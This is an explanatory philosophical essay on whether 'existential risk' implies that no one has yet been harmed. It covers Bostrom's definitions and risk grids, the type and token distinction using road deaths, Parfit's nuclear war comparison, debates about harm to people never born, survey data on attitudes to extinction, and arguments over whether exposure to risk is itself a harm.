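# Does "existential risk" presuppose that no one has been harmed yet? How the term is defined and how it applies to deaths already occurring

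## What "risk", "harm" and "victim" mean in the question

An existential risk is the chance of an event that would wipe out humanity or permanently destroy most of what its future could have been. Examples of such events are an asteroid impact that killed everyone and the rise of an inescapable worldwide dictatorship, under which people would live on with almost none of the good futures once open to them. The event itself is usually called an existential catastrophe, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) distinguish it from the risk in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in 2002, and the term has since become common among people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence and philosophers who write about the long-term future.

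Not everyone would accept that one-sentence definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Greaves (2023) found it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to" and surveyed the rival definitions. They differ partly on whether to judge a catastrophe by the probabilities beforehand or by how history turned out. The wording still varies in recent papers on AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines an existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) instead treats existential catastrophe as "a family of endpoints", including human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. The definitions often agree about which dangers count, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out, and the disputes concern borderline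 cases.

Whether "existential risk" presupposes that no one has been harmed yet depends partly on what "risk", "harm" and "victim" mean, words that people use every day about much smaller dangers. The assumption is easy to make because humanity still exists. Road deaths are a useful example for clarifying the three terms, since nobody doubts that they happen.

### Risk

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's release *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). That is about one death for every 7,000 people alive. In the sentence "Someone who drives to work tomorrow runs a risk of dying on the way", the word "risk" could refer to several things.

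The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007, revised 2022) lists five technical senses of the word. A risk can be an unwanted event that may or may not occur, such as a fatal crash when driving. It can also be the cause of such an event, as when people call drunk driving a risk. Used with a number, the word often means the probability of the event, such as one in 7,000 a year as a crude average for road deaths. In many technical fields it means the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by some measure of how bad the event would be, often the number of people killed. In the fifth sense, from decision theory, a person decides "under risk" when she knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes and "under uncertainty" when she does not.

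Expected loss can rank dangers in a way that surprises people. Suppose that one machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing fifty. The expected loss is 0.001 deaths for the first machine and 0.0005 for the second, so the second counts as half the risk. Some critics find this too rigid, since a cautious person may reasonably want to put extra weight on avoiding large disasters. An American study of reactor safety introduced this meaning of "risk" into risk analysis in 1975, although mathematicians had calculated such averages since the seventeenth century.

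All five senses concern the future. Four of the definitions contain the words "may or may not occur", and the decision-theoretic one concerns a choice made before the outcome is known. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020), guidance for contributors to the United Nations climate panel's reports, likewise says that what matters in a risk is the potential for adverse consequences, "not the actual realisation". The guidance did not go through the panel's formal review. It recommends calling a bad side-effect of climate policy a trade-off instead of a risk when the effect is certain, as when more air conditioning increases the demand for electricity. Applied to road deaths, this rule has a slightly odd result. It is almost certain that a great many people will die in crashes next year, so that fact would hardly qualify as a risk, whereas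 the possibility that a particular driver will be among them plainly would.

"Forward" needs one qualification, because the unknown thing that a risk requires may already be settled. An airline that suspects an engine defect delays the flight, even though the defect is already either there or not. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because a risk exists whenever people have reason, given what they know, to assign the bad outcome some probability. That risk ended when the bomb went off without igniting the atmosphere, and it could never have had a victim.

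### Types of event and single events

A risk can have past victims. One of the encyclopedia's examples is that a smoker has about a 50% risk of having their life shortened by a smoking-related disease. For people who smoke today, that harm is still in the future, but researchers can estimate the risk only because so many smokers have already died.

The distinction between types and tokens, which the American philosopher C. S. Peirce drew in 1906, resolves the puzzle. A token is what Peirce called a "Single event which happens once", or a single object in one place; a type is what many such events or objects have in common. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* gives the example of three Honda Civics in a car park. They are three token cars and one type of car, so "how many cars?" has two correct answers, depending on which the speaker is counting. Some statements are true only of types. For example,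 Liebesman notes that *War and Peace* has been printed thousands of times, although no single copy has.

Road deaths show the same distinction between a type of event and a single event. "The risk of dying on the road" names a familiar type of danger, which has already had millions of victims. Crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, and WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026), a fact sheet published shortly before the 2025 figures, puts the toll at about 1.19 million a year, or nearly six million in five years. The crash that a driver may have tomorrow has no victims, because it has not happened and very likely never will. A type of disaster can therefore be a risk to people now alive and also the cause of many past deaths. Whether "this risk" has had victims depends on whether the phrase means the type or the single event still to come.

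Risks that have already had victims are also easier to estimate. Engineers can infer how often a familiar component fails from long records of its use, and insurers can do something similar for car crashes. A new kind of component has no such record, so experts have to judge. Human extinction is an extreme case of this difficulty, because it has never happened and no one would survive to record it.

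How many past victims a type of event has also depends on how broadly one describes it. The same future event could be described as "a pandemic", which has happened many times, or as "a pandemic that kills every human being", which has never happened. Nothing about the event requires the narrower description. Two people who agree on every fact about the past could therefore disagree about whether a danger has already had victims, because one of them has a broader type in mind.

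### Harm and victims

Here, a victim is someone whom an event has harmed. Philosophers disagree about what harm is. According to *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), a London School of Economics notice about a paper by Adam Wingårdh, the dominant view is that an event harms a person only if the person would have been better off without it. For example, a driver who breaks a leg in a crash would otherwise have arrived at work unhurt. Wingårdh thinks this account fails in most ordinary cases, not only in the contrived ones philosophers usually raise against it. In his view, it is typically neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he would not have been.

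*A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh 2022) describes a broader disagreement. Comparative accounts define harm as being worse off than one would otherwise have been, or than one was before, while non-comparative accounts define it as being badly off, whatever the alternative. Leaving Wingårdh's objection aside, the broken leg is a harm on all of these views, because the driver is worse off than she would have been, worse off than she was before the crash, and in pain. The choice of theory makes little practical difference for injuries of this sort. It matters more when the supposed victims are people who will never be born, which is one reason extinction is a harder case.

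A woman who passes a drunk driver in the oncoming lane and gets home unhurt was still exposed to a risk. Whether that exposure is itself a harm is a separate question. People would ordinarily say she had a lucky escape, and no count of road casualties would include her.

Public bodies that deal with AI separate possible from actual harm in much the same way. *Name it to tame it*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposes the term "AI hazard" for an event in which an AI system is potentially harmful and "AI incident" for one in which the harm is actual. It describes actual harm as "a risk that materialised into harm". *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, as given by the European Commission, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and uses a separate term, "serious incident", for malfunctions that lead to a death or other grave damage.

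The same article's definition of "systemic risk", however, fits this pattern less neatly. The systemic risk of the most capable general-purpose AI models can be significant because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety or society. So a danger can still be called a risk in law after it has begun to do damage, since more damage of the same type may lie ahead. The word "risk" in a document is therefore poor evidence that its drafters thought nobody had been hurt.

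### Three claims inside "no victims yet"

Someone who says that an existential risk has had no victims yet could mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse.

One claim is that the word "risk" refers to something that has not yet happened, or at least that nobody yet knows has happened. This is a point about language and would apply equally to the risk of rain.

Another is the historical claim that the total catastrophe, the one that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, has not occurred. Anyone alive can confirm this if the catastrophe is extinction, but it is much harder to confirm if the catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, since survivors might be living in the aftermath.

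The last and broadest claim is that the process that might one day cause the catastrophe, whether a technology, a practice or a kind of event, has not yet hurt anyone. Checking this means looking at what the process has done to people so far, including people whose deaths did not come close to threatening the species.

Bostrom includes naturally occurring disease in his list of ways humanity might go extinct, and asks what would have happened if AIDS had been as contagious as the common cold. A pandemic that killed everyone could only happen in the future, so it is a risk in every sense of the word. For disease, then, it is true that the catastrophe has not happened, but false that the process that could lead to it has harmed no one. Elsewhere in the same paper, Bostrom names epidemics of influenza, smallpox, plague and AIDS among the disasters that "have occurred many times". Those epidemics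 killed people in enormous numbers, even though humanity survived them.

If "the existential risk" means the chance of one future event that kills everybody, the people who died of smallpox were victims of smallpox and not of an existential risk, and they belong only to the wider type. This distinction works less well for a disaster that takes time. Suppose a new disease ends humanity over two years. The people who die in the first week are victims of the same event that later becomes the catastrophe, not only of the wider type. But during that week billions of others are alive and a vaccine may still arrive in time, so it would be correct to call the outbreak an existential risk even though it has already killed people.

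## Bostrom's definition and the disasters it leaves out, 2002–2013

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in March 2002. He thought people had long practice at coping with accidents, wars and epidemics, but almost none at thinking about disasters from which humanity could never recover. He sorted risks into a grid to separate the two kinds, and several of the deadliest events in history fell outside the cell he called existential.

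### The grid of 2002

Bostrom measures a risk along three dimensions. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which may be one person, a region or a people, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly each member would be affected. Probability is the best current subjective estimate of the chance of the bad outcome.

Intensity has only two levels. An "endurable" disaster may do great damage, but its targets can recover or find ways of coping. A "terminal" disaster either annihilates them or cripples them irreversibly, so that they have far less chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. Death is terminal for an individual, but so is a lifetime prison sentence or permanent severe brain injury. Leaving probability aside, three scopes and two intensities make six cells, and Bostrom gives an example for each:

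| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The clause about potential makes the category much wider than extinction. He mainly had in mind the potential to become a "posthuman" society, whose members would have much greater mental and physical capacities, and much longer lives, than people have today.

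Bostrom's definition is so wide that only one of his four categories of existential disaster, the bang, has to kill anyone. A bang is a fairly sudden disaster that kills everyone, such as the release of an engineered virus. In a crunch, human life goes on but never reaches the posthuman stage, perhaps because civilization has collapsed and too little easily mined coal and oil is left to rebuild it. A shriek is a posthuman future that achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, for instance because it reflects the wishes of one very powerful mind. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value.

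### Genocide, world war and the "ripples"

Bostrom gives genocide as his example of a disaster that is terminal but local. He means the annihilation of a whole people, and adds that "this happened to several Indian nations". He therefore accepts that some groups have already suffered terminal disasters. He excludes these from the existential category only because the rest of humankind survived.

A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, goes into the global endurable cell because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom calls such events "extremely horrible" and warns that "endurable" does not mean acceptable or minor. He notes that the same war could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted ethnic groups, so one event can belong in several cells, depending on whose fate one describes. A limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan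 would be terminal for the cities it destroyed, but in his view it would not be an existential risk.

Bostrom writes that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst of the disasters people know best are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He includes both world wars, the Black Death, smallpox and the Chernobyl accident. He argues that they made little difference to the total of happiness and suffering in human life, and did not decide what would become of the species in the long run. The claim about suffering is hard to accept, since the Second World War alone killed tens of millions of people. It is plausible only if the total covers all of history, or the future as well. But the definition does not depend on this claim, since it excludes these disasters as long as the species kept its long-term prospects. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book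 *Calamity Theory*, describes historical violence on a planetary scale as "consigned to the less risky category" by this scheme, and later critics pressed the objection hardest over genocide.

Bostrom's test is whether the damage to humankind is permanent, and the number of dead matters only so far as it affects that. A world tyranny that murders millions but falls after ten years is endurable, while a stable world government that holds back technology forever is a crunch, and so an existential disaster, even if it never kills anyone. Bostrom writes that if humanity never developed an advanced technological civilization, it would have "fallen victims of an existential disaster", although its members might live out their lives without knowing what they had missed.

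This makes the labels hard to apply during an event. People in the first year of a Nazi-style world empire could not know whether it would last a decade or forever, so they could not confidently call it endurable. If they had reason to fear that it would be permanent, they faced an existential risk in Bostrom's sense, even though the regime was already killing people.

### Why an existential risk needs no precedent

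Bostrom considers the atomic test of 1945 the first man-made existential risk, because uncertainty about whether it would exterminate humankind was enough to make it one. He also counts nuclear war as an existential risk, as long as nobody can be sure that it would not exterminate humankind.

Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), illustrates the rule with the example of a cave. Someone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in the cave has reason to treat it as unsafe, even if it is empty. He adds that a reassuring calculation may contain a mistake. A scientific analysis might put the chance of some disaster at one in a billion but have a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed. If the true chance of disaster given such a flaw is one in a thousand, the possibility of error contributes a risk of one in a million (0.001 × 0.001), a thousand times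 the analysis's estimate. Most of the risk then comes from doubt about the analysis, and the disaster may turn out to be physically impossible.

If risk depends on what people reasonably believe, some past disasters may qualify too. In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom says one could argue for counting pandemics and close encounters with comets as large early existential risks, because people in earlier centuries had so little information that it might not have been unreasonable for them to think the end was near. He does not endorse this argument, and in 2002 he had written that, apart from asteroids and comets, there were probably no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century. If the argument is right, the Black Death could have been an existential risk for medieval Europeans while it was killing them.

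Bostrom's main practical reason for treating existential risks as a separate category is that trial and error will not work. With most dangers, societies can see what happens, limit the damage and do better next time, as when engineers change a car's design after investigators study a crash. With existential risks, he writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." Societies also lack habits and institutions suited to such risks, and may not fear them enough, because "we have never yet witnessed such disasters". He concludes that governments must act before the danger has been visibly demonstrated, since the demonstration might be the existential disaster itself. In the most extreme case, he would accept a pre-emptive attack on a country that was developing a technology capable of destroying the biosphere and refused all regulation.

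This argument applies most strictly to extinction. The survivors of a crunch could work out what had gone wrong, but they could no longer fix it. People can also learn from smaller disasters of the same type. Bostrom points out that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate how often large ones occur, but he thinks that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

Bostrom warns against taking reassurance from humanity's survival so far, because nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species. Suppose that natural disasters sterilize 99 out of every 100 Earth-like planets before intelligent life evolves. If there are enough planets, a few will still produce historians, all of whom will find that their ancestors survived. They would find the same thing if disasters sterilized only one planet in a hundred. Because of this observation selection effect, a record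 of survival does little to show how often such disasters occur.

It is uncertain how much the selection effect weakens the evidence. In 2002, Bostrom said that an essential part of the method for reasoning about it did not yet exist. By 2013, he said that humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years makes it unlikely that a natural disaster will end it in the next hundred, though he noted that selection effects weaken this argument somewhat. There is no similarly long record of surviving new technologies. Catastrophes that leave survivors do not raise the problem of missing observers, because the survivors could in principle look back on what happened.

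### The revision of 2013

In his 2013 paper in *Global Policy*, Bostrom reworded the definition so that an existential risk threatens either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its chances of developing well. The word "premature" matters because extinction need not be a catastrophe. If humanity achieved a reasonably large part of its potential and then died out when the universe could no longer support life, he would call this an existential success. He also does not use "humanity" to mean the biological species, and he thinks it might be a very good thing if people changed themselves so much that they were no longer *Homo sapiens*.

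He also replaced the six cells with a finer grid. In it, "severity" replaces "intensity" and has three main levels: imperceptible, endurable and crushing, where crushing means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. Scope now includes trans-generational risks, which affect humanity for numerous generations, and pan-generational risks, which affect all, or almost all, future generations.

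| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Loss of one hair | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Warming of 0.01°C | Thinning of the ozone layer | A short-lived global tyranny |
| Trans-generational | Loss of one species of beetle | A dark age | Ageing |
| Pan-generational | Loss of one original Picasso | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risk |

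The finer grid changes how Bostrom describes disasters that have victims. In 2002 he classed a ten-year Nazi-style empire as "endurable". In 2013 he classed a short-lived global tyranny as "crushing", which puts it in the same column as existential risk. Only its short duration keeps it out of the existential cell. "Crushing" is the more accurate word, because people who are murdered do not endure the disaster. He still classes genocide as a crushing event of local scope.

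Ageing is harder to classify because it kills people everywhere, so it could look both global and terminal on the 2002 grid. *A New Typology of Risks*, a page from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), points out that although ageing affects every individual, the population does not grow old and die. Bostrom's later grid puts ageing just below existential risk, as crushing for many generations but presumably not all of them, since medicine might one day stop it.

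Bostrom replaces bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with four new classes of existential risk. He defines them in terms of "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilization collapses without recovering, stays on a plateau, or keeps collapsing and recovering.
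- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". One example is a rich civilization of machines with no conscious experience. Another is a good beginning that is bound to degenerate.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events permanently ruin them.

Bostrom says that extinction and stagnation can be identified from facts alone, while identifying flawed realisation or subsequent ruination also requires a judgment about what is valuable. He gives one example that he expects nearly everyone to accept: a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers go unused. He writes that this would be an existential catastrophe "if not reversed". The people in the example are already suffering, but whether their situation counts as an existential catastrophe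 depends on whether it is later reversed.

Two of Bostrom's remarks about value seem to conflict. He calls a risk "a prospect that is negatively evaluated", so people cannot call something a risk without regarding it as in some way bad. Yet he also says that the definition of existential catastrophe does not require it to be bad all things considered, since one catastrophe might, for example, prevent a worse one. The remarks are compatible if "negatively evaluated" refers to the ordinary standard by which people judge a possible loss, and "all things considered" to their judgment after weighing everything else. The definition also became broader on this point. In 2002 Bostrom had said that if it really were better not to exist, collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. From 2013 every premature extinction counts, even if some theory of value would welcome it.

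In the revised paper, Bostrom again presents the disasters of the twentieth century as comparatively small, printing a graph of world population on which he says the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register". He then says that even if an existential catastrophe caused a visible drop on such a graph, the main reason it would be especially bad is the loss of the future. He supports this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone.

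His arithmetic shows how large he thinks that loss is. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> people could live lives of normal length. Reducing the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>−8</sup>) would then be worth a hundred million lives on average. The calculation assumes that lives usually have positive value, that their value adds up, and that it does not depend on whether the people already exist. Bostrom uses the calculation to argue for giving existential risk priority over other problems, but someone who rejected these assumptions could still use his definition.

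### What Bostrom says about harm so far

"No victims yet" could simply mean that a risk is still to come, and Bostrom's wording supports this reading. His 2002 definition describes what an adverse outcome "would" do. In 2013 he calls a risk a "prospect" and asks people to mobilise against "hypothetical future harm".

Bostrom also writes in *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013), "No existential catastrophe has ever occurred." In an interview with Global Policy, he said that existential risk "has never happened in all of human history", using "risk" loosely for the event itself. These are statements about history that neither definition includes. If a permanent collapse had happened five hundred years ago, both definitions would classify it as an existential catastrophe.

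It is much less clear that Bostrom thinks the dangerous processes have harmed nobody. He comes closest to saying so in the 2002 paper, where he writes that existential risks "don't currently cause suffering in any living creature" to explain why work to reduce them gives donors less of a warm glow than other good causes do. The remark makes more sense if it refers only to the final catastrophes, which have not happened and so have hurt nobody. It would be false if it covered every process that might one day end humanity, because his own list of dangers includes disease and nuclear weapons, and both had killed many people by 2002.

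In a similar passage in the FAQ, Bostrom suggests that the topic can seem impersonal because "there are no specific identifiable victims", and no heart-rending pictures of injured children. This too is about motivation, since he offers it as part of an explanation of why the field had been neglected. Neither definition requires that no one has been harmed yet, so an outbreak that had already killed people could still meet both.

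A footnote to the remark about suffering adds an exception. Some people may think that a good posthuman future should include a large share of the people alive now. On that view, every death today removes part of what made the future desirable, and even a smooth transition eighty years from now would come too late for almost everyone. Bostrom writes that the current global death rate (150,000 people a day, by his figure) would then be part of an "ongoing, potentially existential, disaster". He does not endorse the view, and says it raises a profound problem about value that he will not try to resolve. But he could describe the deaths this way without changing his definition, so in 2002 he already allowed that an existential disaster might be under way and killing people.

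## Who the victims of an extinction would be

An event that wiped out humanity tomorrow would kill about eight billion people. It would also prevent the births of everyone who would have lived afterwards, and they might have outnumbered the dead by more than a million to one. The dead would clearly be victims, but philosophers disagree about whether people who are never born can be victims too, and about how much their absence contributes to the badness of extinction.

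### Parfit's comparison and the missing future

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and 99%, but he thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater.

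Parfit's view depends on giving great weight to humanity's future. With today's population, the first step would kill about 7.9 billion people and the second another 80 million, each of whom would lose no more than the others had. If only deaths counted, his view would be plainly wrong. But those 80 million would be the only people left who could rebuild civilization and have descendants, so their deaths would end humanity's future as well.

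Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives suggests how much weight the loss of those lives might deserve, since the eight billion people alive today are less than a millionth of that number. Schubert, Caviola and Faber note in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) that Bostrom considers this estimate conservative and thinks future lives could be considerably better than the average life now.

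Deaths among people alive now count for very little in this sum. The tiny reduction in risk that Bostrom values at a hundred million lives would save, on average, only 80 of them (8 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup>). Deaths that have already happened make just as little difference. If a danger had killed a billion people and still threatened to kill everyone else, almost as many future lives would be at stake as if it had killed nobody. So the calculation does not assume that nobody has been harmed yet.

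Greaves writes that people call the tsunami of December 2004 a catastrophe partly because they count the deaths it caused as part of the event. She says the immediate losses in an existential catastrophe would also be large by any normal standard, but that people who use the term are mainly thinking of the catastrophe's effects across the whole future.

### Whether people who are never born can be victims

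It is hard to see how extinction could harm someone who never exists, since she has no life that could have gone better. On a comparative account of harm, a victim is worse off than she would otherwise have been, but a person who is never conceived is not in any condition. A defender of this account could reply that not existing amounts to a welfare of zero, so missing a happy life is a loss. Someone who holds a non-comparative account, on which harm is being badly off, cannot give this reply, because a person who does not exist is not badly off.

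Many philosophers conclude that the people whose births an extinction would prevent are not victims. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist, so extinction is bad because of what it does to the people who die or suffer in it, and the births it prevents don't make it worse. Owen Clifton, whose paper on the subject Queen's University summarised on its website, reports the common objection that people have reason "to make people happy, not to make happy people". He also describes a problem with measuring the loss by total happiness. A dystopia with an enormous population could contain more happiness than a utopia with a small one, yet only the loss of the utopia seems terrible.

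In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and involve psychological trauma. She assesses them as a contractualist, which means, roughly, that she takes an act to be wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. She argues that only the last two count on this view, because only they give an actual person grounds for complaint.

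In her view, how wrong an extinction would be depends heavily on how it comes about. A nuclear war that killed everyone would be wrong for the same reasons as one that killed 99% of people, though slightly more people would have a complaint. If everyone freely decided not to have children and the last generation died contentedly of old age, it is hard to see whom they would have wronged. A virus that made everyone infertile would be different, even if it killed no one, because many people would be distressed at being unable to have children.

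Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that it does not matter exactly when humanity disappears. This has some force, because the species cannot last forever and some generation has to be the last. Postponing extinction only changes which people experience being that generation. But the argument holds only if additional generations are not valuable in themselves, which Parfit and Bostrom would deny. It also gives no reason to be indifferent to a violent extinction tomorrow, which would cut short the lives of eight billion people.

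In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) dispute the assumption, shared by Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick, that merely possible people cannot be harmed by never existing and so have no claim to be brought into existence. They argue that nothing in either philosopher's own moral theory requires this assumption. But if possible people have claims to exist, a couple who decide against having a child would seem to be failing somebody, and few people believe that. Anyone who thinks possible people have such claims needs to explain why they are easy to override in one family but not for the whole species.

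A permanent worldwide dictatorship raises a different problem, because its future victims would exist. Suppose it lasts a thousand years and makes most people miserable. It would change who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations nobody alive would have been born without it. If their lives are still worth living, it is difficult to say that the dictatorship made them worse off, since they would otherwise never have existed. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A non-comparative account of harm handles the case more easily, because these people are badly off whatever the alternative was. Greaves expects that even people who do not think extinction enormously bad would regard at least some disasters of this kind as existential catastrophes.

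Extinction is still a major concern on a person-affecting view, because reducing its probability by one percentage point would save 80 million existing people on average, more than die in road crashes in half a century. But the view removes the enormous difference in scale between extinction and other disasters. Someone who holds it would compare the people an existential catastrophe might kill with the people dying of other causes now, and the second group could sometimes deserve priority.

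### Reasons that do not depend on victims

Extinction might be very bad even if the unborn are not victims and nobody dies early. Greaves mentions that the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler defends the importance of the future on grounds other than welfare. In one of his thought experiments, everyone becomes infertile, but the people already alive live out their normal lives. He thinks many of them would lose confidence in the point of what they were doing. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little reason to look for a cure that would take fifty years to find.

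Scheffler concludes that people care about the survival of humanity more than they realise, because much of what they value depends on it. Valuing a language or a tradition of music partly means wanting it to continue. If it died out, something valuable would be gone, whether or not anyone was left to miss it. The researcher despairs because she already thought the future mattered, so her despair is not what makes it matter. This is a reply to the objection that the example does have victims, since the despair of the infertile generation is itself a harm.

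Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against views that value humanity for its own sake, in addition to the welfare of future lives. He thinks these views are attractive at first but inevitably run into conflicts involving that additional value. One test is a future in which humanity and its culture survive but almost everyone is wretched. If survival matters for its own sake, there is some reason to want that future, which anyone who cares only about how people's lives go will find hard to accept.

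### What people say when researchers ask them

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess about what most people would say. They replaced his nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and his 99% with 80%, to make recovery more believable. Participants first ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that immediately kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and total death worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

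The researchers put this question to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 students at Oxford. In Britain and the United States they assigned people at random to the plain version or one of four others. One version replaced people with zebras. Another had the catastrophe sterilise people instead of killing them. A third reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and the last said that this future would be better than today "in every conceivable way". The students saw only the plain and utopian versions, as did 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The percentages who found extinction uniquely bad were as follows:

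| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people. Indifference to extinction does not explain their view, since 78% of the 183 Americans in a separate survey called extinction bad. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people feel strongly for the victims and therefore focus on the immediate deaths, which are four times as numerous in the first step as in the second. They also think that people neglect the long-term consequences unless prompted to consider them.

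The evidence for the second explanation is stronger. Reminding people of the long term raised the percentage significantly in both countries. The best test of the first explanation is the sterilisation version, in which nobody dies. Its result was clear in Britain but fell just short of statistical significance in the United States (p = 0.059). The zebra version had the expected effect in both countries, but that may be because people are used to thinking of animals as species and of humans as individuals. The researchers did not directly measure how much attention participants paid to the deaths.

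The researchers recruited the people devoted to existential risk through a newsletter and social media groups. The group was small and mostly male, and only 28 members answered the final question in the plain version. Still, the gap between 86% and about 20% is very large. People in the field and members of the public may both be horrified by extinction but have different losses in mind, which could explain why outsiders sometimes feel that people who talk about existential risk are indifferent to those who are dying.

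More recent surveys show that people do care about more than the deaths, at least when a questionnaire offers them other reasons to choose from. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within about a century would be bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. Only the last reason is about the immediate victims. Participants thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average considered both bad.

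But they do not usually put extinction first. When 251 Americans ranked eight issues for society, they placed reducing the risk of extinction below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but above transport and car crashes. Coleman and colleagues suggest that many people may see relieving suffering now as more urgent than safeguarding the future, but they did not examine this rigorously.

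### Whether exposure to a risk is itself a harm

Everyone alive today is exposed to whatever chance of extinction there is. If exposure is itself a harm, an existential risk could already have eight billion victims, even if the catastrophe never comes.

Under negligence law, people generally cannot sue over a risk that never harmed them. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, explain that a worker whose employer recklessly endangered him cannot sue for negligence if he comes to no harm. They propose letting people sue over the creation of a foreseeable, unreasonable risk even if no harm results. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, doubts that exposure alone is a harm, at least if the risk is only a statistical frequency. He argues that imposing such a risk should be neither a tort nor a crime if liability requires harm.

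In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued that risk is itself a harm. She starts from a common definition of harm as a setback to someone's legitimate interests. She argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so imposing one on someone sets back that interest and makes their life go worse. She also argues that most people would rather not face a chance of being harmed, and that thwarting this preference harms them.

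In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe (2021) rejects this argument. He considers only "pure" risks, which never lead to the harm they threaten and which the potential victim doesn't know about. In one of his cases, Beth secretly points a revolver at Adam and pulls the trigger. She reasonably believes that one of the six chambers holds a bullet, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. The one-in-six risk exists only in Beth's mind, so Rowe says it cannot have set back any of Adam's interests.

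His other case involves a real lottery. Beth has a machine that will shoot Adam if it draws ball number 13 out of twenty. Rowe asks when the risk begins to harm Adam. It cannot be before Beth starts the machine, because there is no risk yet, or after the machine has drawn a ball, because the matter is settled. That leaves the time while the balls are spinning. But if a perfect predictor could tell that number 13 would not come up, someone who knew this and looked after Adam's interests would pay nothing to have the machine switched off. Paying would be sensible if the risk itself were harming him.

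Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that the predictor case contains no risk. He proposes defining objective probability as the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows all the relevant facts that can be known. If perfect prediction is possible, the ideal reasoner gives number 13 a probability of zero, so Adam is not at risk. If it is not possible, Adam may be at risk, and Rowe has not shown that removing the risk would be worth nothing to Adam. Stefánsson compares risk to temperature. Hot weather can make it unsafe for someone to run whether or not she knows how hot it is, and an undetected heart condition can likewise set back her interest in safety even if it never causes a heart attack.

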